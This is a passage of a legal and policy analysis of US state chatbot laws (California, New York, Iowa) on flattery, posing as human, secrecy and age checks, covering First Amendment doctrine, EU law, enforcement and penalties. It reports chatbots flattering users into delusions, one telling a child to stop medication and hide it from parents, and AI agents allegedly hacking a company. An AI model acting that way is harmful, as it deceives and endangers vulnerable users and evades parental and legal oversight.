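The table compares the enacted texts as published by LegiScan (*Companion chatbots*, 2025), GovBuddy, the New York State Senate (*S. 9051--B*, 2026) and the Iowa General Assembly (*Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*).

| | California SB 243 (2025) | California SB 1119, Adam's Law (2026) | New York S9051-B (2026) | Iowa SF 2417 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as human | Notice required if a reasonable person would be misled | No claims to be human | No suggestion that it is human or alive, even as a fictional character | No statements that would make a reasonable person think it human |
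| Claiming feelings | No rule | No claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | No suggestion that it experiences human emotions | No claims to be sentient, no simulated emotional dependence on a minor |
| Flattery | No rule | None that is excessive and disproportionate to the context | None | No rule |
| Encouraging secrecy | No rule | No encouragement to hide use or evade parental controls | No encouragement to keep conversations secret | No rule |
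| Who is protected | Everyone, with extra reminders for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s | Mainly known minors, with a disclosure rule for everyone |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

New York's law is the strictest. California and Iowa require operators to take "reasonable measures" against the listed conduct, so a company that trained and tested its chatbot carefully has a defense if the chatbot does one of these things anyway. New York makes it unlawful to provide the banned features at all. Its law also covers nearly any AI system that holds a conversation, except customer-service bots, workplace tools and narrow research aids, while California's two laws cover only systems that can sustain a human-like relationship.

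Rules for children may also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. New York requires operators to check a user's age by an approved method before offering features banned for minors. An adult whose age the operator hasn't established may therefore get the children's version. Iowa mostly avoids this by protecting users the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, are under 18. But its clause on posing as human, though in a section headed "minors", refers to any "reasonable individual", so it may cover adults too.

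New York already had a rule for users of all ages. Under a law that took effect in November 2025, AI companions must remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

Children in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including a similar reminder every three hours, but its own duties toward children start only on July 1, 2027. The act doesn't delay the deletion, and California statutes normally take effect on January 1.

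### Why legislators agreed on these rules

SB 243 passed the California Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, even though all seven of its sponsors were Democrats (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025). Adam's Law had one Republican among its nine sponsors (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Iowa's legislature and the New York Assembly each passed a chatbot bill unanimously (Government Technology, *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor's Desk*; Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*).

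Concern for children probably explains most of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* traces legislators' interest to a series of incidents and lawsuits involving chatbots. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill, cited the death of Adam Raine. Supporters of a neutrality rule have no comparable victim to cite. Even Trump, in his order against state AI laws, told officials not to propose overriding state protections for children.

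People can also support these rules for different reasons. Kara Warme, a Republican state senator in Iowa, said she wanted chatbots to be "less deceptive" and spoke of the value of human connection, according to Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling, AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots*. Bores wanted to prevent deaths. Both can support a ban on telling a child that a chatbot is human, and neither party loses anything by it, whereas defining a neutral answer on abortion would immediately create winners and losers.

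Specific wording also helped, but it can't explain the votes for the flattery clauses, which are vague. SB 243 had no flattery clause. When California legislators added one a year later, opposition fell from three votes to none in the Senate and rose only from one to four in the Assembly. Hardly any legislators seem to have considered the clause a reason to vote no.

Some chatbot bills may win unanimous votes because they require little of the companies. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in six states that closely resembled a new Oregon law but added limits on companies' liability. Five of them exempted chatbots housed within another service, and Google supported three. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while children remained unprotected. Iowa's law has a similar exemption for chatbots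 inside other software, and it doesn't let families sue. A unanimous vote for an undemanding rule is weaker evidence of agreement than one for a demanding rule.

### Terms that remain contested

The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the law doesn't define "flattery or sycophancy" or "personal opinions". The Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained that the language was vague and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to Geo.tv's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

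The complaint has some merit. Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot which of two essay drafts is better. "I prefer the second" looks like a personal opinion, which New York bans whether or not the child asked for it, while "The second has a clearer argument" expresses nearly the same judgment and is probably lawful. The clause makes sense as a rule against pretending to have preferences, but a developer could comply by having the chatbot reword its opinions without "I". The ban on posing as a fictional or real human could also stop a history student from interviewing a simulated Abraham Lincoln, even though she knows Lincoln is dead.

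Consciousness is another contested term. New York's text forbids chatbots to deceive children about their "non-sentient nature," and so treats non-sentience as a fact. If a chatbot tells a child that nobody knows for certain whether it is conscious, it has made no claim that California forbids, but a New York prosecutor could call the answer deceptive.

New York's attorney general can issue rules that settle some of these questions. She can also add design features to the list if she finds that they simulate companionship or deceive minors. New York may therefore get clearer definitions than California, where judges will have to supply them. But one official will have a lot of influence over New York's definitions.

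### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

If a chatbot's words aren't speech in the constitutional sense, a state can regulate them almost as freely as it regulates ordinary products. If they are, the test depends on the kind of rule. A rule that applies to words because of their content usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws pass this test. A rule that burdens speech regardless of its content faces intermediate scrutiny. The state then needs only an important interest, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary to serve it.

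The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on chatbots. The nearest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to show them. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, applies this reasoning to AI by comparing OpenAI's model specification, which includes instructions for ChatGPT to avoid gore and use reliable sources, to the moderation guidelines that the Court treated as expressive.

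Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also rely on older cases. The Supreme Court protected video games even though their content changes with what the player does. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), democracy activists sued the Chinese search company Baidu, saying it had hidden their work from American users. A federal judge in New York dismissed the lawsuit because the choice of search results was Baidu's to make. On that reasoning, a state probably couldn't stop a Chinese developer from offering Americans a chatbot that plays down the famine under Mao.

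Users have free-speech rights too, and these may matter more than the developer's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail without first having to ask the post office for it, relying on the readers' rights rather than the foreign senders'. A chatbot user can make a similar claim even if no human chose the sentence she is reading.

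The main reply is that a chatbot's output is the behavior of a product. Megan Garcia made this argument when she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots. FIRE supported the company's claim to First Amendment protection. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company hadn't explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech.

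Her order came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI and Google settled several such lawsuits in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech, apparently including Garcia's, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case.

An older case shows how a court might treat some chatbot answers differently from others. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose what to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product, because it didn't want authors to fear liability for ideas. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass. A chatbot is like the book when it discusses the morality of abortion, but closer to the chart when it tells a patient how many pills to take.

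The majority in *Moody* left room for a narrower reply. It said it wasn't deciding about feeds that respond only to users' behavior and give people what they seem to want, without applying any standard of the company's own. The ACLU mentions this distinction in a footnote, but it could matter for flattery. A developer that follows a written specification has made an editorial choice, but if its model flatters people only because users rewarded flattery in training, it is harder to say what the developer was expressing. The free-speech claim is weaker still if the developer's own specification forbids sycophancy, as OpenAI's does, because the company would have to defend in court its right to publish something it has told the public it doesn't want to publish.

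Even the civil-liberties groups accept that some of what an AI system does isn't speech. The ACLU argues that an AI system's rejection of job applicants is conduct, and that discrimination in hiring is illegal commercial activity whether a manager or a computer does it. This argument would protect much of Colorado's law on automated decisions from a free-speech challenge, but not the flattery or neutrality rules, which concern only what a chatbot says.

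Courts will probably treat most ordinary chatbot conversation as speech. The argument from users' rights doesn't depend on whether a machine can express itself, and if chatbot conversation weren't speech, a state could ban chatbots from criticizing its governor. But a family could still sue over a carelessly designed product, and a state could regulate the parts of a chatbot that have little to do with ideas.

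### Whether false statements lose protection

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting, saying he had won the Medal of Honor. Federal prosecutors charged him under a law against false claims to military honors, which the Supreme Court struck down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). In the leading opinion, four of the nine justices said that falsehood alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. The government can punish fraud, perjury and defamation because those lies cause a particular legal harm. Without that limit, the justices thought, officials could list subjects on which making a false statement was a crime.

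Two more justices agreed with the result but applied a more lenient test. They accepted that some laws against lying may be valid, but worried most about laws against false statements on philosophy, religion, history and the social sciences, because officials might use them to punish unpopular views.

*Alvarez* is a serious problem for any American law based on *Truthful AI*, which proposes penalizing negligent falsehoods without tracing the harm each one caused. American law can make a newspaper compensate a private citizen for negligently printing a damaging falsehood about her, but she has to show an injury. A law could probably make a company pay the tenant who lost his home because its chatbot gave him the wrong notice period. A general duty to avoid negligent falsehoods, with fines whether or not anyone suffered, would be much harder to defend. A law against the "careless speech" that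 worries Wachter and colleagues would be harder still, because the damage they describe has no identifiable victim.

The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising or other misleading commercial speech, so a state could probably punish a dealer whose chatbot makes false claims about a gearbox to sell a car. But this exception doesn't cover everything a company charges for. A publisher's novels aren't advertisements, even though it sells them. Similarly, a chatbot's answer to a subscriber's question about the minimum wage doesn't become commercial speech because she pays $20 a month.

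One clause in Adam's Law covers a chatbot that asks a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This clause fits the commercial exception unusually well because such a request is a misleading sales pitch.

### What a state can make a developer disclose

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised in the 1980s that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that Ohio could require him to say so. A state may compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

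In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected two California disclosure rules for pregnancy centers. The first required licensed centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered low-cost abortions. The Court objected that this notice concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject. The second required unlicensed centers to state that they weren't licensed medical facilities. This notice was plainly factual, but the Court rejected it too, because the state hadn't shown that people were confused and because the requirement, which could mean posting the notice in as many as thirteen languages, was too burdensome.

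These limits affect the case for mandating disclosure instead of values. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The ACLU cites the ruling among several decisions against forcing platforms to state their views on disputed subjects. A law that made every AI developer publish its definition of political bias would look similar and could be open to the same challenge. The FTC's proposed disclosure of "ideological objectives" has the same weakness. EFF and its allies suggest a rule on publishing existing system prompts, which would be safer.

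### What the government can require as a customer

The government can generally decide what to buy. EFF and its allies, who oppose almost everything else in the Trump administration's approach to neutral AI, concede that the 2025 order may well be lawful as it applies to models federal agencies buy. An agency that wants a chatbot to summarize tax rules doesn't have to buy one that adds political commentary.

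A government's freedom as a purchaser has limits, however. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made private groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight AIDS. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded program. By the same reasoning, an agency may insist on a neutral chatbot for its own staff but may not require the developer to change the version it sells to everyone else. The Court held in 1996 that officials also can't cancel a contract to punish a company for protected speech, in a case brought by a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized his county's commissioners.

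The GSA clause makes violations of these limits hard to prove because it lets officials suspend a model without giving a reason. If an official suspends a model because of what the developer's public chatbot said about the president, the developer may have a good claim of retaliation but little evidence for it.

### Three rules under these tests

Nobody appears to have challenged any of the four chatbot laws in court as of late November 2026. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups called New York's law unconstitutionally vague and overly broad as soon as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. The social media cases give some idea of how a lawsuit might go.

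Of the state honesty rules, the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI is the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The disclosure is true, it is about the company's own product, and no political or religious group disputes it. SB 243 requires the notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so it closely fits the purpose of preventing deception, for which *Zauderer* allows required disclosures.

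Requiring repeated reminders is a little riskier legally. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued New York over mandatory warnings about social media. NetChoice argues that the warnings repeatedly interrupt users, unlike a label on a package (Stempel, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*). A year earlier, a federal judge had blocked Colorado's required health disclosures to young social media users, finding that they would probably fail strict scrutiny (Mealey's, 2025, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*). Colorado has appealed.

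Unlike those warnings, the statement "I am an AI" doesn't make a disputed claim about health. But SB 243 also requires chatbots to tell known minors to take a break, which is advice rather than fact. A court could strike down that requirement and still uphold the AI disclosure.

**"Do not flatter a minor excessively"** is more doubtful. FIRE relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter, and it required proof that the games caused harm. California's studies showed at most a small correlation, and its own expert had found similar effects from cartoons. Under the same test, the state would need evidence that excessive praise from chatbots harms children. The Stanford experiment on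 agreeable AI is suggestive but doesn't prove such harm.

California's best reply is that courts have lately allowed more regulation of products for children. In November 2025, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce restrictions on addictive social media features for minors. The court concluded that the law was probably content-neutral and would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, as quoted in Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025). Goldman, a law professor who opposes such laws, doesn't expect the Supreme Court to be much more protective of speech. But in December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can be harmful, because it prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

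The Florida decision supports some parts of Adam's Law more than it supports the flattery clause. The law's default limits on time, notifications and memory apply whatever the chatbot says, so a court could treat them like Florida's restrictions. But the flattery clause regulates content, because nobody can tell whether praise is excessive without reading it. FIRE objects to the default limits too, since a one-hour limit ends a lawful conversation.

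Legislators also weakened their case by removing the definition of sycophancy. That definition would have made the clause look like a rule against a manipulative sales technique. Vague rules about speech are especially suspect because people avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking them. A judge could uphold the clause by reading the removed definition back into it. New York's flat ban on flattery would be harder to uphold, since saying "good question" might violate it.

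In December 2025, a federal judge dismissed X's challenge to Minnesota's law on political deepfakes because X hadn't shown that it ever spread them with the knowledge or intent the law required, as Goldman describes. A chatbot company that challenges either clause may likewise have to show that its own product is likely to flatter children. A trade group can sue on its members' behalf, but it usually has to show that at least one of them faces a real risk of prosecution.

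A law requiring private developers to make their chatbots ideologically neutral would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge. The Texas law in *Moody* also aimed at balance, and the Supreme Court majority wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. The closest thing to a successful neutrality mandate is the fairness doctrine, under which the Federal Communications Commission once made broadcasters cover both sides of public controversies. The Court upheld it in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Five years later, the Court refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. AI models, like newspapers, don't face the scarcity that broadcasting did, since anyone with enough money can train a model, just as anyone can in principle start a newspaper.

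A few companies dominate AI, so a legislator might revive the scarcity argument. EFF and its allies answer that concentration is a reason to enforce competition law. They ask how Americans would react if an agency told newspapers to prove their accuracy or print a warning about their ideology. The comparison shows why even a sincerely neutral official couldn't apply such a rule without deciding which views need correcting. It is a little unfair, though, because readers can see a newspaper's political slant more easily than users can see a chatbot's.

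Officials also don't need to win a case to influence what developers do. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to punish anyone wrote to book distributors about titles it found objectionable, and a distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held this to be unconstitutional censorship. EFF and its allies think the FTC's policy statement could work the same way, because a cautious developer may change its model rather than wait to see whether the agency sues.

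The same principle would protect developers from a Democratic administration that wanted every chatbot to explain systemic racism. For private products, the First Amendment therefore provides much of the restraint on legislation sought by people who want to persuade the public before legislating, and that restraint remains even after the public is persuaded. It limits rules against specific deceptions much less, and American legislators have agreed most easily on those rules.

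The age checks could be vulnerable even if the rules on conversation survive. In *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports that NetChoice sued over another New York law, which covers what social media companies may deliver to minors. That law is probably the SAFE for Kids Act. If so, the case matters for chatbots because New York's chatbot law borrows the act's methods for checking ages. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography websites, but a state has a stronger claim to keep children away from pornography than from a chatbot that praises their essays.

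### How European law differs

European courts weigh what a restriction achieves against how much speech it limits, rather than starting from a presumption that a rule about content is invalid. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and "necessary in a democratic society" for listed aims, such as protecting health or the rights of others. Judges often give governments some latitude when applying this test.

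The difference is greatest for neutrality. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the license of a television channel that had repeatedly broken rules on balanced news. The court considered how serious the breaches were, what lighter penalties regulators had tried first and whether the channel could still publish elsewhere. The court has not decided whether a state could impose similar rules on a chatbot. A European government could at least argue for such rules, though it would need to show that the regulator was independent and the penalty proportionate.

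False speech has some protection in Europe too. In 2005 the same court ruled for a Ukrainian lawyer who had received a suspended prison sentence for passing around a forged newspaper that falsely reported a presidential candidate's death. The court considered that he hadn't written it, that only a few people had seen it, and that the sentence was severe. An American judge might well have reached the same result, but would have been less likely to consider how few people saw the newspaper.

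The European Union has already enacted at least part of two of the three rules. Its AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit the vulnerabilities of children in ways that distort their behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That prohibition might cover a chatbot that used praise to get a lonely child to give up her friends, but it would not cover one that merely called her short story wonderful. European regulators are therefore less likely than Californian ones to have to judge the quality of the story.

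## How a mandate would be enforced and revised

Suppose a companion chatbot has told a fourteen-year-old for six months that every story they write is brilliant. Whether it has broken a rule against excessive praise depends partly on who decides, and a government can give that decision to at least five kinds of people.

| Route | Who interprets the standard | Who pays if they are too strict | Who pays if they are too lenient |
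|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Licensing officials | The developer, and users who wait for the product | Users, who may treat approval as a guarantee |
| Independent audit | The auditor | The developer, which pays for changes it didn't need | Users |
| Regulator or attorney general | The official who picks the case, then a judge | The developer, which pays its lawyers even if it wins | Users |
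| Private lawsuit | A judge and jury | The developer, and users who get a more timid chatbot | The injured person |
| Loss of government contracts | Purchasing officials | The contractor, and staff who lose a useful tool | The agency and the people it serves |

Approval before release gives officials the most power over a disputed value. A Chinese company can't launch a public chatbot until the internet regulator is satisfied, so in practice the regulator decides what harms the national image. American officials would have less freedom. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. Approval makes most sense for harm that nobody can undo after release. It makes less sense for flattery, which usually does its damage slowly and which a developer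 can correct with an update.

Auditors cost the state less because developers pay them, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can expect a lenient interpretation of "excessive". *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A state could pay AI auditors in the same way, though a second team would find it harder to repeat measurements of praise than of smoke.

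An attorney general can begin by suing over chatbot praise that almost nobody would defend and let judges develop the standard from there. A jury may not need to define the value, because it decides whether a product's design injured somebody. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) concerns Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities after developing delusions about a theory of faster-than-light travel. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". A jury could decide his case without setting a limit on praise for everybody else. But jurors would know what happened to Irwin, and people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Juries can also disagree, and a developer that sells one model everywhere may have to satisfy the strictest.

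Of the enforcers, government buyers act fastest but give the least explanation for their decisions. A contractor suspended under the GSA clause could lose the business without knowing what the standard was.

### A warning under existing law

States can already act against some AI flattery without a new statute. On December 9, 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025; letter posted by the Iowa Attorney General, 2025).

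The letter defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which includes flattering users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger. It defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". Read literally, that definition includes minor errors such as a wrong date, but the letter's examples are much more serious. One chatbot reassured a user that crazy people don't ask whether they are crazy. Another told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents.

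The attorneys general relied mainly on general duties in state law: to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Among other things, they wanted companies to test models for sycophancy before release, recall products they couldn't fix, keep revenue targets out of safety decisions, allow independent audits, and notify users who had received harmful outputs.

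Many of these demands go well beyond the laws behind them. An ordinary deception statute doesn't require a company to keep a public log of incidents or respond to the worst ones within 24 hours. A company could refuse without breaking the law, although a cautious one might comply to avoid a lawsuit. The letter let officials press for a fairly detailed standard on sycophancy that no legislature had passed. The FTC's critics fear its policy statement will do the same for accuracy.

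### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight complaints, often spoken of as one suit, share lawyers and contain large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans and Arizona's is a Democrat.

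The deception claim concerns OpenAI's advertising more than any particular answer. Idaho alleges that the company misled the public into believing ChatGPT was a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first", according to its complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. The state argues that this led people to trust and use ChatGPT more, and that OpenAI gained data and revenue as a result. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

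A judge can decide such a claim without a theory of sycophancy, but she has to establish what OpenAI promised, what it knew and whether the promise was true. Much will depend on how specific the promises were. A court might treat "safe" as too general to mislead anyone, but it can check whether "always-on teen safety protections" were always on. Florida's earlier suit also cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents those protections, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

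Florida also argues that OpenAI's assurances about accuracy conflict with an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The state is thus trying to enforce a kind of truthfulness standard that OpenAI set for itself in its marketing.

OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It told the Associated Press that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't answer the complaints, which concern the most vulnerable users. A thousand teenagers could average 14 minutes if 980 of them spent 10 minutes and the other 20 spent three and a half hours.

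Some of the states want more than honest advertising. According to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), one demand would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would impose a value mandate on one company and would have to decide whose values counted, without any legislature having voted on the answer.

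The eight suits were still pending in mid-November, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true. Florida sued first, in June. A federal judge sent its case back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Texas has also sued. California sued on November 16 over OpenAI's agents hacking another company, and it also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

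A day later, Oregon made flattery itself part of its case against OpenAI, accusing the company of engineering "sycophantic responses calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear", according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). If Oregon wins on that point, a consumer law written long before chatbots will restrict flattery for adults as well as children.

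### Whether states need new statutes

EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed Florida's suit, saying "No law has an AI exemption". EPIC is right that the older laws apply, and they already cover the most serious harms and the most specific false promises. That weakens the claim that children have no legal protection until a legislature defines flattery.

Existing law has gaps, however. Deception law depends on what a company has told its customers, so it would be hard to use against a firm whose chatbot is endlessly supportive, as advertised. Negligence and nuisance claims can cover more conduct, but a developer may learn what the law requires only years after it trained the model. It may never learn if the cases settle, as Character.AI did with several families.

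A court order or settlement also binds only the defendant. OpenAI says it wants policies that apply "to the entire AI industry—not just one company". As a defendant, it has an interest in saying this, but the point is fair. When Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026, its new child-safety measures didn't bind its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones.

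The people who bring these cases have their own incentives. In April 2026, the Iowa Attorney General asked to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI for a contingent fee, normally a share of whatever the state recovers (*Retention of Special Counsel*, 2026). Taxpayers risk little if the case fails, but lawyers on those terms may prefer a large settlement to a ruling that establishes what the law requires of every developer.

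A new statute would add most by requiring things that older laws don't, such as tests before release, audits and publication of a model's instructions. These requirements would also make the older laws easier to enforce. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* reports that Virginia, which sued over sexualized images made with Grok, quoted the model's system prompt, which included the instruction to "assume good intent". The company had published that prompt, but other companies may be less willing to publish theirs after seeing a prosecutor use one, unless the law requires it. A ban on "excessive" praise would add less, because it gives developers hardly any more notice of what the law requires than negligence law does.

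### What auditors check

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law for the largest AI developers, mainly has independent auditors check whether a company is following the safety framework it wrote. An auditor can report that a company skipped a test it promised. But a company whose chatbot flatters everyone could still get a clean report if its framework doesn't mention flattery. Under this approach, auditors don't have to choose values, but companies have an incentive to promise little.

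Two California bills address who audits and certifies AI. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defense in injury lawsuits. Neither text defined an honest or neutral answer. Under SB 813, legislators would leave much of the judgment to the private bodies, which would have to decide what counted as acceptable risk.

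Adam's Law goes further than any of these because its audits also cover a company's controls on flattery. California's legislators left auditors to decide how much to examine. An auditor could confirm only that the company has a flattery policy and tests for it, or she could also ask whether the policy is strict enough, which would require her to form her own view of how much praise a child should get.

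### What a penalty is worth to a large company

Iowa's chatbot law caps penalties at $500,000, which is 0.00125% of a year's revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $1.2 billion for the same company.

A company deciding whether to comply would also consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is 10%, the expected penalty is $50,000 in Iowa and $120 million under the European ceiling. If flattery keeps users talking, it might earn the company an extra 1% of revenue, or $400 million. Iowa's penalty couldn't outweigh that gain even if the state caught every violation. The maximum European fine would outweigh it only if the company had more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion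 to outweigh the gain.

These two penalties are for breaching different duties, so the comparison shows only how much the size of a fine matters. Iowa's covers how chatbots treat users, including whether they pose as human. The European one covers duties such as documenting a model, respecting copyright and, for the most powerful models, managing systemic risks. A European regulator couldn't impose it on a company merely because its chatbot flattered a child. The AI Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation carries a higher maximum fine of 7%.

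Besides fines, companies respond to court orders to change a product and to bad publicity, which can drive customers away. Iowa's cap matters less than it seems to because the state's October suit relies on older consumer law rather than the chatbot law, which doesn't take effect until July 2027. Oregon says its injury is at least $2.035 billion, based on how many children in the state use or can use ChatGPT.

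Large penalties work badly with vague standards. If a careful company still has a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a $1.2 billion fine, its expected loss is $60 million, and it could reasonably spend up to that much to look innocent. The easiest way might be to strip all encouragement from its chatbot, including the kind a struggling child needs. Detectors that wrongly flag honest or suitable answers make this more likely. A legislature that wants heavy fines should reserve them for conduct that is easy to recognize, such as telling a child that a chatbot is human.

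### How to make an early law correctable

**Expiry dates** address Devlin's worry about moral laws that nobody dares to repeal. If California's flattery clause lapsed automatically, no legislator would have to cast a repeal vote that could look like support for flattering children. Britain's trial suspension of hanging would likewise have lapsed without a further vote. American federal officials have also put a two-year limit on the memorandum on truthful and neutral AI.

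A law with an expiry date has to run long enough for legislators to learn from it. A two-year limit on Adam's Law would end it at about the time the first audits arrived. Companies might also wait out a short law instead of complying. Legislators can also renew a law without examining it, as Congress repeatedly did with surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act. An expiry date doesn't address the objection from R Street and ICLE that the government shouldn't judge truth or ideology, even temporarily.

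Scheduled review is less disruptive because the law stays in force while somebody reconsiders it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires the European Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. This fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But a legislature can ignore a review, especially once auditors and compliance staff have a stake in the old definition. A review would have more effect if the disputed clause expired unless legislators acted on the findings.

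Pilot periods let people judge a rule after living with it. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city center. Traffic into the center fell by about a fifth, the charge became more popular in the city, and a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it in a referendum afterward. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes opposed it, so the result depended on who counted as the public.

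A chatbot pilot could be more informative than Stockholm's, because a developer can give blunter replies to a random half of its users and compare the two groups. This would help answer the objection that voters are consenting to something they haven't experienced. Because it would only partly address the fear that people would come to approve of a mandate because they live under it, researchers should also measure outcomes besides approval, such as whether children's writing improved.

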